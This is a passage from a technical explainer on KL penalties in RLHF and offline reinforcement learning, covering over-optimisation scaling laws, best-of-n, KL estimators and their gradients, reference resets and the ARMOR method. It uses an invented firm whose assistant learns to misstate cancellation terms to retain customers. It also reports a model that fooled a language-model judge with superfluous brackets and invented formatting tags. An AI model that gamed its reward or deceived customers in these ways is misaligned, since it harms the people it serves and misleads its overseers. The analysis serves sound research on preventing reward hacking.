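Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results and fitted significantly better than growth in proportion to M or its square root. It also held when the labels were noisy. The test usefully extends the 2022 experiment to newer models, but a firm can't calculate its own budget from the formula because it doesn't know p. The limit also levels off where real quality may fall, so it can't be used to estimate the damage from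 optimising too far.

In both studies, the gold model that supplied the labels also judged the results. Gao and colleagues regard this as the main limitation of their work, because it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The invented firm has this kind of mismatch, so more records of averted cancellations would not justify letting the assistant move further from the staff's behaviour.

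### The penalty and early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty in one set of experiments. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, measured by KL. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller KL, but an unpenalised run had the same gold reward when it passed through that KL. They concluded that the penalty's effect on the gold reward was similar to that of early stopping.

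The penalty raised the *proxy* reward at a given KL but not the gold reward, so the gap between the two was wider, and the researchers left the penalty out of their other runs. They also saw signs that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. PPO itself discourages large departures from a recent version of the policy, so even the runs without the penalty were somewhat restrained.

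Sinha and colleagues' idealised analysis, in which longer training has the same effect as a smaller β, predicts something like this. The difference in proxy reward shows that real training departs from that analysis. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL, but he cites no experiment for the claim, and it conflicts with Gao and colleagues' measurements.

If the equivalence holds for a firm's own set-up, changing β and changing the number of training steps both move the policy along the same curve. A single long run with many saved copies can then trace that curve with less compute than a separate run for each β. The penalty is still useful because a penalised run can settle near the chosen point, while an unpenalised run passes through it and someone has to notice in time. To decide which to use, the engineers can compare the reviewers' scores for one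 penalised and one unpenalised policy at the same KL.

The penalty also has drawbacks. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it slows training and may not improve the result. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the more basic objection that a policy confined to a smaller region around the reference still maximises a faulty proxy within that region. The same objection applies to early stopping, which doesn't correct the proxy either.

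### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n needs no training of the policy, which makes it a convenient way to test a proxy before reinforcement learning. A larger n corresponds to a weaker penalty. To calculate its KL, let u be the fraction of the reference policy's replies that score below a given reply. For a random reply, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n u^(n−1), so the divergence is

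KL = ∫ n u^(n−1) log[n u^(n−1)] du = log n − (n−1)/n

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. This gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the formula by this route. The equality requires that no two replies have the same score and that no single reply has an appreciable probability, which is nearly true of long texts. In general the formula is only an upper bound, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves.

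The gap can be large when there are only a few possible replies. If the invented firm drew n replies from its clone and sent the one with the highest proxy reward, the actual KL would be 0.49 nats for n = 4 and 1.19 nats for n = 16. Many of the draws would be identical, and choosing among identical replies doesn't change what the firm sends.

The best-of-16 policy misstates the terms in 1.6% of replies and has a true value of 0.574. The best KL-penalised policy at the same KL divergence, 1.19 nats, misstates them in 16% of replies and has a true value of 0.32. Best-of-n can't make any reply more than n times as common as it was before, while the penalised policy has made misstatements nearly 160 times as common. However, best-of-16 requires the firm to generate and score 16 replies for every one it sends.

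Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to over-optimise it. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. They advise against using KL to compare how hard two methods have optimised. A policy can change in ways that increase KL but don't affect the reward, and a small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

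### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that direct preference optimization (DPO) over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

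For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. With weak penalties, the policy was often at its best after a quarter of one pass through the data, and further training made it worse. IPO stayed closer to the reference than the others at the same β, and its largest model showed little or no over-optimisation. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. Policy size mattered more here than in the gold-model experiment, where its effect was weak, perhaps because in these methods the policy also serves as the reward model.

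Rafailov and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fits these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in √KL, the form of the best-of-n curve, fits about equally well. So the experiment supports a rise and fall but doesn't distinguish between the two formulas.

They trace the problem to the loss, which compares only replies that appear in the data. Suppose the data contain two replies, and one rater prefers the first while another prefers the second. The loss is then at its lowest when the model gives each reply half the probability, but it is equally low when the model gives all the probability to a third, unrated reply. With realistic amounts of data, most possible replies are unrated, and in a small test problem all three methods moved probability onto such replies.

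The usual training statistics also did not help to identify the best policy. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy with which the model ranked preferred replies was clearly related to the win rate, so choosing β by validation accuracy would have been almost the same as choosing it at random.

Length was part of the problem, since raters often prefer longer answers. Changes in smaller models, and in models held to smaller KL budgets, followed length more closely. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest feature that predicts the preference. If so, a strong penalty could make a policy learn the crudest part of its reward first. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not prevent the decline.

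### Correcting the reward

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, deal with length in the reward model instead. They first tested β alone and found that a larger value stopped replies from growing too long, but also kept the policy close to the original model and lowered its quality score. They compared training settings by plotting that score against average reply length, so that a method could not win by exploiting the judge's bias towards long answers. A firm that knows how its policy tends to exploit the reward can likewise plot quality against that behaviour as well as against KL.

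Their reward model has two outputs that together predict human preferences. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other not to, and reinforcement learning uses only the second. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy on held-out preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. In most comparisons between policies with similar average lengths, those trained on the corrected reward scored higher, and human raters also preferred them.

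The correction was incomplete. When the better of two replies was the shorter one, the original reward model picked it 39% of the time and *ODIN*'s picked it 45% of the time, which is still below chance. The method also needs someone to identify and measure the misleading feature. Counting words is easy, but a firm that wanted to remove misstated terms from its reward this way would first need a reliable detector for them.

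A *pessimistic* reward model is meant to remove the need to name each fault in advance. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) start with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly use it to pick the best of 64 sampled replies. They then adjust the model to lower the winners' scores relative to those of the reference policy's replies, while still training it to predict the recorded preferences. A reply that scored well without much support in the data should lose its advantage.

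They then trained summarisation policies with PPO against both reward models, with and without a KL penalty. To calculate the win rates, another language model compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
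| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The first two rows are among the clearest evidence for the penalty, since removing it ruined the policy. The last row shows that a policy can be very far from its reference and still be good. With the pessimistic reward, the penalty lowered the win rate. But the best policies in the two halves of the table are only 0.6 points apart, so pessimism made the penalty unnecessary but didn't clearly produce a better policy. The models had only about a billion parameters, and a sweep of β might change the ranking.

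*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by restricting the policy to the kinds of reply on which its reward model was trained. The policy's gold reward kept rising at distances from the reference policy where the gold reward of policies with an ordinary KL penalty, at several strengths, had already begun to fall. The paper's explanation is that the replies a reward model can judge accurately are not simply those closest to the reference policy. A KL limit small enough to exclude all the unfamiliar replies therefore also excludes many familiar ones.

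Ackermann and colleagues use a different warning sign, a large training gradient. They argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy, where a small change in the reply causes a large change in its score, so they penalise the size of the gradient to keep the policy away from such peaks. In one run, a small model learned to fool the language model marking its mathematics, and the gradient grew just as the true reward collapsed. Their method did better than a KL penalty across several language tasks. They do not show that it keeps the policy out of broad, flat regions where the proxy is wrong.

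Misstated terms are probably an error of that kind, because many wordings of the same falsehood would keep customers from leaving. The recorded outcomes also support the high score, so a pessimistic reward model would not lower it much. For this firm, subtracting the harm of misstatements from the reward is still the more useful correction.

### Reading a KL figure

When the method, reference, reward model and kind of task are all fixed, KL is a good measure of how far along the curve a policy has moved. Engineers can use it to compare runs at different values of β, or to notice when a run has gone well beyond the distances they have checked. Lambert adds that a very large value can reveal a bug or a broken model. But no KL value is safe in general. Xu and colleagues' best policy reached 114 nats, which would be alarming with their ordinary reward model. The invented firm's assistant already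 does worse than its staff at 0.72 nats, a value that would look harmless in most language-model experiments. A firm that replaces its reward model or reference therefore has to measure the curve again.

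## Applying the penalty during training

The reference, the divergence and β together define which policy is best. A training program has to find that policy from sampled replies, and small choices in its code can change the penalty's strength or direction, or stop it from having any effect.

### One training step

The current policy writes replies to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The program then runs both the policy and the reference over the finished replies. In the example code that Lambert gives, it records the log-probability that each model assigns to every token (a word or part of a word), adds these up over the reply, and subtracts the reference's total from the policy's. The result is the log ratio of the reply's two probabilities, and the penalised score is

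r(y) − β × [ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y)]

The update then makes replies with above-average scores more probable and the rest less probable.

Suppose the invented subscription firm trains at β = 0.2. The policy starts as a copy of the clone, so every log ratio is zero and a misstatement of the cancellation terms scores its full 0.95, against an average of 0.451. Updates therefore make misstatements more common, which raises their penalty. When they reach 1.0% of replies, their log ratio is 2.35 and their score is 0.95 − 0.2 × 2.35 = 0.48. By then discounts, solved problems and handovers also score 0.48. Solved problems and handovers have become rarer than they were among the staff, so their log ratios are negative and the penalty term raises their scores. With all four scores equal, the updates no longer favour any reply and training settles.

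PPO's *clipping* rule also limits how far the policy moves, but it measures from the version that generated the current batch. With a typical limit of 20%, once a reply has become 20% more probable, the batch gives no further incentive to raise its probability. The next batch starts from the updated policy, so these increases can compound. Misstatements that grew by 20% per batch would go from one reply in a thousand to more than half of all replies in 35 batches. In language models the limit applies to each token, so a whole reply's probability can change faster than that. Clipping steadies individual updates, but a KL penalty is needed to limit the total distance from the staff's behaviour.

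### Three estimates of the divergence

The log ratio of a single sampled reply is an estimate of the KL divergence, and its average over the policy's replies is exactly right. Programs commonly use this estimate or one of two alternatives, which became popular through a blog post by the researcher John Schulman. With ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y), they are

k1 = −ln ρ

k2 = (ln ρ)²/2

k3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

The table gives their values for the firm's best policy at β = 0.2, whose true divergence is 0.156 nats.

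| Reply | Share of replies | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 40.2% | −0.40 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Offer a discount | 54.7% | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Hand over to a person | 4.0% | −0.90 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Misstate the terms | 1.0% | 2.35 | 2.76 | 1.45 |
| Average | | 0.156 | 0.176 | 0.156 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

A divergence is never negative, but k1 is negative for 44% of these replies, and its average over four replies is negative 29% of the time. k3 adds ρ − 1 to k1. This term averages zero under the policy and offsets much of the variation in k1. k3 therefore keeps the right average and varies far less than k1, and it is never negative. k2 also varies less than k1, but its average is about 13% too high here.

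*Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes another way to reduce the noise in k1, called Rao–Blackwellisation. In a language model, this means averaging exactly over all possible next tokens at each step, whereas k1 uses only the token the policy sampled.

### The right average with the wrong gradient

For a chart of how far the policy has moved, k3 is usually a better choice than k1. Training needs something else, the *gradient* of the divergence, written ∇, which describes how it changes with each of the model's parameters. The parameters affect the average of an estimate in two ways: they change the estimate for each reply, and they change how often the policy gives that reply. For any estimate k,

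∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k ∇ln π]

If engineers add the estimate to the training loss and use automatic differentiation, the software treats the sampled replies as fixed data and computes only the first term on the right. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) works out what is left in each case, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same results.

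For k1, the reference is fixed, so ∇k1 = ∇ln π. Its average is

Σ π ∇ln π = Σ ∇π = ∇Σ π = ∇1 = 0

So a k1 loss adds noise to the update and no penalty.

The derivative of k2 is ln(π/π_ref) ∇ln π, or k1 ∇ln π, which is the second term of the formula for k1. The first term of that formula averages zero, so the average of the second term is the whole gradient of KL(π‖π_ref). Differentiating k2 therefore gives the right gradient on average, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the KL itself.

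For k3, the derivative is ∇ln π − ρ ∇ln π. The first part averages zero again, and the second part averages

−Σ π × (π_ref/π) × ∇ln π = −Σ π_ref ∇ln π = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

This is the gradient of the forward divergence, which cloning minimises. Tang and Munos, who call this direction "reverse", also show that the penalty here is accidental. Multiplying the ρ − 1 in k3 by any constant λ keeps the average of the estimate correct but changes the strength of the penalty in the loss in proportion to λ, and at λ = 0 the penalty disappears.

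For the invented firm at β = 0.2, the penalty the engineers intended gives a policy that misstates the terms in 1.0% of replies and has a true value of 0.491. If they put k3 in the loss, the best policy is the one for a forward penalty of the same strength. That policy misstates the terms in 58% of replies and has a true value of −0.381. The forward penalty does much worse because it takes almost no account of how rarely the staff misstated the terms.

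The gap isn't always this large in language models. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001, and the correct gradient and the k3 loss gave similar accuracy at the same KL. They suggest that the two divergences are nearly equal when the policy has changed very little. In a second experiment, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by reducing the divergence between them, which was large at the start. The correct gradient steadily reduced it, while the k3 loss barely reduced it.

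That experiment also exposed a problem with long texts. Many programs compute a separate loss for each token, which includes that token's own log ratio but omits its effect on later tokens. For example, an assistant that opens with "Unfortunately, your contract" has made a misstatement more likely, but its wording may not depart from the staff's until several words later. When Tang and Munos included the later log ratios in each token's gradient, the divergence fell faster.

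### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

Instead of using the estimate as a loss, the program can subtract it from the reward as a plain number, as in the training step above. The update then follows the second term of the gradient formula, E_π[k ∇ln π]. This is the correct gradient for k1, but for k3 it is the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) *minus* that of KL(π_ref‖π), so the program partly rewards the policy for abandoning what the reference did. In the table of estimates, handovers have fallen from 9.9% of replies to 4.0%, and k1 gives them a bonus that would help to restore them. k3 gives them a larger penalty than the average reply, so they become rarer still.

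*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested all four combinations of k1 and k3 on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at values of β from 0.05 to 1. Both models learned to solve mathematics problems, with a program checking their answers.

| Estimate and placement | Penalty applied on average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | KL(π‖π_ref) | Stable, best scores |
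| k1 in the loss | None | Unstable at several strengths |
| k3 in the reward | KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π) | Partial or complete collapse at every strength |
| k3 in the loss | KL(π_ref‖π), token by token | Stable, lower scores |

At β = 0.05, the Qwen model trained with k1 in the reward scored about 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics than the one with k3 in the loss, and 19% higher on science questions outside its training. For the Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%. The comparison matters in practice because GRPO, a popular variant of PPO that compares each reply with the average of a group of replies to the same prompt, uses k3 in the loss.

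A k1 loss can be worse than no penalty, because its noise can destabilise training. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) tested it on diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in several passes. The estimated KL fell below zero and the gradient grew out of control.

For a firm that wants the policies described by the exponential formula, the safest choice is k1 in the reward, with k3 for monitoring. k2 in the loss gives the same gradient for whole replies, but a token-by-token version again misses the influence of early words on later ones. These recommendations assume that the current policy wrote the replies. Large training runs often save time by learning *asynchronously*, from replies that an older version wrote, and then none of the four combinations gives exactly the right gradient. Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward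 and k3 in the loss still stabilised several asynchronous runs that were unstable without a penalty.

### Adjusting β during the run

Engineers who know how far they want the policy to move can set a target KL and let the program adjust β. Ziegler and colleagues used a rule of this kind in some of their experiments on GPT-2:

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e)

Here e is the relative error, (measured KL − target)/target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2. Each update raises β by up to 2% if the policy has moved too far from the reference, or lowers it by up to 2% if the policy is too close. With a target of 0.156 nats, β should settle near 0.2 for the firm's assistant. If someone later doubled all the rewards, the rule would raise β to 0.4 without being retuned.

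Because a new policy has a KL of zero, the rule begins by weakening the penalty. If the policy takes 50 updates to reach the target, β falls from 0.2 to 0.073 on the way, and the policy may overshoot the target before the penalty recovers. When a policy discovers a profitable hack, its KL usually jumps if β is fixed, but it may hardly change if β is adaptive, because the program raises the penalty in response. Engineers using an adaptive β therefore need to watch β as well as the KL.

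### Moving the reference

As a policy improves, a penalty for departing from a fixed reference pulls it more strongly towards behaviour it has already improved on. Some engineers therefore *reset* the reference, replacing it at intervals with a copy of the current policy. *EMA Policy Gradient* proposes a smoother version, in which the reference is a moving average of the policy.

If each round of training reaches its optimum, resets are equivalent to a weaker penalty. Call the original reference π₀ and the policy after k rounds π_k. The exponential formula gives the result of one round:

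π_k(y) ∝ π_(k−1)(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one". Substituting the same formula for π_(k−1), then for π_(k−2), and so on back to π₀, multiplies k identical exponentials:

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(k r(y)/β) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/(β/k))

This is the optimum for a single round at strength β/k, which completes the proof. Ackermann and colleagues derive the result this way. If β varies between rounds, the equivalent single round has a 1/β equal to the sum of the rounds' 1/β values. The table shows the invented firm over four rounds at β = 0.2.

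| Round | Equivalent single β | KL from this round's reference | KL from the staff | Misstatements | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.0% | 0.491 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 7.9% | 0.431 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.36 | 2.4 | 37% | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 78% | −0.648 |

An engineer who measured only the KL from the current reference would never see it exceed 0.37 nats, even as the assistant came to deceive most of its customers. A firm that resets its reference should keep the original clone and measure the KL from that too.

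In a 2026 experiment, however, Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference worked better than using the equivalent weaker penalty. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger "gold" reward model to supply the preferences and judge the results. One run used β = 0.3 and reset its reference every 200 steps. After five resets, its optimum should have matched that of a run with β = 0.06 and a fixed reference. The two runs had similar proxy rewards at that point, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. None of the fixed β values they tested matched the resets, nor did a schedule that kept the original reference and lowered β at the theoretically equivalent rate.

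The size of the advantage varied. At the best penalty strengths for each method, the gold model preferred the trained policy's summaries to the dataset's this often:

| Policy | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the advantage to the path training takes. The gradient shrinks late in each round, after the proxy reward has levelled off, and they found that the reward model was also more accurate for the policy at that stage. Each new round then starts where the proxy is more reliable.

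Part of the advantage could come from the type of penalty rather than the path. They put the penalty in the loss, using the standard code from TRL, a library that Tang and Munos list among those their criticism may affect. If that code applied k3, the penalty was a forward one, and the proof above doesn't cover it. In the cancellation example, two rounds with a forward penalty at β = 1 end with 0.4% misstatements and a true value of 0.467, while one round at β = 0.5 ends with 1.6% and 0.449. The proxy rewards are close, at 0.474 and 0.481. This matches the pattern in the experiment, without any difference in the path. Repeating the experiment with k1 in the reward would show how much of the advantage remains.

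Whatever the explanation, the result doesn't show that resets are safe for a firm whose metric is wrong. The proxy learned from data labelled by the gold model, so its mistakes were errors of learning. At the invented firm, misstatements really do keep customers, and each additional round multiplies the odds of misstatements again.

### Training without the penalty

Many engineers have removed the penalty where a program can check the answers. DAPO, a widely used 2025 recipe for training models to reason, leaves it out, as do the recipes for the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3. Ackermann and colleagues report that engineers remove the penalty to let the policy move further from its starting point, and that the developers of Kimi K2 kept it for stability. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for very long training runs, also kept the penalty and added resets to stop it from dominating the objective.

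The results of Shah and colleagues give some support for removing the penalty, since a smaller β gave higher scores in their stable runs on mathematics. Reinforcement learning also tends to stay fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty. Lambert describes a study by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal which found that, among the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to reach one with a small KL divergence from the original model. In their experiments, this divergence predicted very well how much the model forgot of its earlier abilities. But this tendency gives little protection against reward hacking when the high-scoring policy closest to the original model is one that exploits the reward.

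Ackermann and colleagues compared training with and without a penalty on three kinds of reward. In the first, they trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow instructions, using a reward model trained on the preferences of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. For this reward, the table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano judged the models' answers better than reference answers. The other rows show accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward for these problems came from either a program or another language model, which was given the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. Both mathematics rewards included points for formatting.

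| Reward and policy size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Program, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
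| Language-model judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty helped in all five rows where the policy could exploit a learned judge, and in neither of the two rows where a program checked the answers. In the last row, the model trained without a penalty learned to raise the judge's score by adding superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the penalty, accuracy rose to 55.5%.

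That figure comes from a single run, and nobody tuned β for the mathematics tasks, so a better setting might have narrowed the gap to the last column. All the runs in the reward-model rows were stopped early based on their win rate during training. The penalty still added as much as nine percentage points, which is evidence against Gao and colleagues' finding that it does no more than early stopping.

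Accuracy can fall even when the check is correct. On a harder set of mathematics problems, an unpenalised model kept its accuracy on the easiest questions after step 250, but its accuracy on the hardest fell from 15.2% to 14.3% by step 1,000.

Whether to keep the penalty depends on whether the policy can earn the reward in a way the firm would reject. The invented firm's assistant can do this, even though a program can count averted cancellations exactly.

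### Penalising the gradient

The last column of the table shows the results of Ackermann and colleagues' own method, which penalises the size of the training gradient. At each step, the program computes the ordinary gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it and computes the gradient again on the same replies. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the parameters to make the gradient smaller, and the program adds a multiple of that change to the update.

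This needs a second pass through the model, but that adds little time. In one set of mathematics runs, an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the replies took 7.4 seconds. On hard questions, the method also avoided the decline just described, and accuracy rose from 15.4% to 16.2% over the same period.

The gradient penalty did better than the KL penalty in every row of the table. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction experiment with new reward models, it beat the KL penalty all three times, by between 1.6 and 3.2 points. Resets did best with the most accurate of the three reward models. The gradient penalty doesn't use a reference policy, so it does nothing to preserve the staff's habits where they don't affect the proxy. A firm that wants its assistant to keep sounding like its staff would still need something that compares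 the two.

### ARMOR's tests of β

Performance can fall late in a long training run even when the reward is a fixed check on the answers. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and no KL penalty. The model kept getting more of its training problems right, while its score on a separate mathematics competition rose and then fell. The reward was the same in both cases, so this is closer to overfitting than to over-optimisation of a faulty proxy.

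Training resumed from the best saved version, which also served as the reference for a KL penalty tested at four strengths. At β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline. At β = 1, it prevented the decline, but the model stopped improving. The results were similar with the k2 and k3 KL estimators in the loss, so the choice between those two gradients doesn't explain the failure. Using the original base model as the reference made performance deteriorate quickly.

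Measurements after 100 further steps suggest why. A larger β sharply reduced KL(π‖π_ref), but KL(π_ref‖π) remained much higher. The model was mostly writing solutions that the reference might have written, but it had stopped writing many of the others. A reverse penalty only lightly penalises this loss, as it does when the invented firm's assistant stops making handovers.

Huang and colleagues replaced the penalty with two changes. For each problem, the training batch includes one correct solution written by the reference, alongside the policy's own attempts. The update also treats the policy and the reference as a mixture, which allows larger changes to steps to which the reference assigns high probability. After about 200 more training steps, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score over three competition sets rose from 40.6% to 45.8%. Qwen3-8B-Base's average rose from 45.6% to 54.3%.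 The method generates about 25% more text. Huang and colleagues chose which versions to report by their score on one of the three sets, which probably inflates that score slightly, but both models also improved on the other two.

The reference solutions were essential for stability. Without them, the mixture update reached a higher peak than DAPO and then declined. Training that used the reference solutions but not the mixture was stable but stopped improving sooner. Resetting the reference helped in moderation. The 7-billion-parameter model did better when the reference was reset every 80 to 160 steps than when it was never reset. The 8-billion-parameter model improved quickly with a reset at every step but later declined, unless the reference was frozen after the first 110 or 180 steps.

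InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, used a simpler version of the same idea. Lambert explains that reinforcement learning had worsened the model's performance on standard language tests, so its developers added a term to the objective that rewarded it for giving high probability to ordinary text from its original training. The invented firm could similarly add a cloning loss on its staff's conversations. But neither method lowers the reward for a misstatement. If the firm trained with ARMOR and counted a reply as correct whenever the customer stayed, 99.8% of the clone's "correct" replies would be honest, but the assistant would still earn its highest reward by misstating the terms.

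## Keeping bidding and ranking policies close to logged decisions

A chatbot in training can write new replies and get scores for them within seconds. But a system that bids for advertising space or ranks ads has to spend real money or show something to a real user to find out whether a decision was good. Firms therefore often train such systems on logs of past decisions, which is called *offline reinforcement learning*. Its defining constraint, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), is that the analyst has a fixed record of choices and can't go back and make different ones.

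The actions are different too. A bid is a number, a ranking is one of a vast number of possible orders, and a controller setting can govern thousands of later bids. Most possible actions do not appear in the log in a comparable situation.

### Guessing the value of unlogged actions

An offline learner usually fits a *critic*, Q(s, a), which predicts the total reward that follows action a in situation s. It then moves the policy towards actions with high predictions. Logged outcomes correct the critic's predictions only for logged actions, so overestimates for other actions go uncorrected, and the policy tends to choose those actions.

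Suppose 1,000 possible bids are all equally good and the critic's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The bid that looks best will on average look 0.32 better than it is. With nine possible bids, the figure is 0.15. The problem is worse when rewards from later bids count, because the critic's estimate for each bid is then based partly on its estimate for the next, including that estimate's error. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bias for 1,000 bids grows towards 3.2. *Improving TD3-BC* (2022) warns that such compounding can lead to very poor policies or make learning collapse.

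A critic's estimates can also be wrong for actions that appear in the logs. If staff bid more whenever they expected a sale, for reasons the log doesn't record, the critic will attribute sales to high bids that would have happened anyway. Rawat notes that observed choices often correlate with unrecorded causes of the outcome. Imitation doesn't correct this error, but randomising some actions when the logs are collected does.

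### Imitating the logged action

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how little they had to change an existing algorithm to make it work offline. They started from TD3, which trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to reduce overestimation, and added a behaviour-cloning term. They report that the result, TD3+BC, matched the best offline methods of the time. Its policy maximises the average over the log of

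λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

Here π(s) is the single action the policy takes in situation s, and a is the logged action. A larger λ gives the critic more influence, so λ works like 1/β in a KL penalty between Gaussian policies with the same fixed variance.

Suppose a firm measures each bid in cents above the best possible bid, so the best bid is 0, and a bid of a has the value −a². Its logged bids centre on 2. If the critic is accurate and value and imitation have equal weight (λ = 1), the learner maximises −a² − (a − 2)². Setting the derivative to zero gives −2a − 2(a − 2) = 0, so the learner settles at a = 1. For other weights, it settles at a = 2/(1 + λ), where λ is the weight on value relative to imitation.

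The critic's estimated value is −4 for a bid of 2, −1 for a bid of 1 and 0 for a bid of 0. If these estimates are right, the imitating learner, which bids 1, gets three-quarters of the possible improvement over bidding 2. If the critic is wrong and 2 was the best bid, a learner that trusted it completely would bid 0 and lose 4. The imitating learner would lose only 1, so the imitation term prevents three-quarters of the loss.

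No finite λ brings the learner to 0. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this more generally. At the best action, the critic's value is flat, so a tiny move barely changes it, while the imitation term still slopes towards the logged action. The learner can therefore always improve its combined score by moving away from the best action. In a two-dimensional experiment with 10,000 logged actions centred on (2, 2) and the best action at (0, 0), learners with three kinds of imitation term all stopped between the two points. Poor logs therefore limit performance, much as a weak reference does for a chat assistant.

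The meaning of equal weights depends on the code. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) explains that TD3+BC divides the critic's values by their average absolute size in each batch, so engineers don't have to retune λ when they switch from dollars to cents. But if the logged bids have a standard deviation of 1 around their centre, the average absolute value is 5, and the learner settles at 1.67 instead of 1. If every bid also earned a fixed bonus of 100, the learner would settle at 1.98, even though the bonus doesn't change which bid is best.

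A squared-distance term also works badly when the log mixes different habits. If half the staff bid 0 and half bid 4, the term pulls the learner towards 2, which nobody bid. *Expert or not?* (2025) observes that logs often mix expert behaviour with behaviour irrelevant to the task, and that cloning can then perform poorly. The term also compares only actions, so it can miss small changes that gradually lead to very different situations, which an occupancy penalty would register.

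### Replacing poor logged actions

*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* proposes sometimes replacing the logged action that the policy imitates with the action chosen by a slowly updated copy of the policy. For each logged situation, the method finds the direction in which the critic's value estimate rises fastest from the policy's current action, and imitates whichever of the two actions lies closer to that direction. If it picks the copy's action and that action's estimated value is unusually far from the average for logged actions, it gives imitation less weight. Replacement begins halfway through training.

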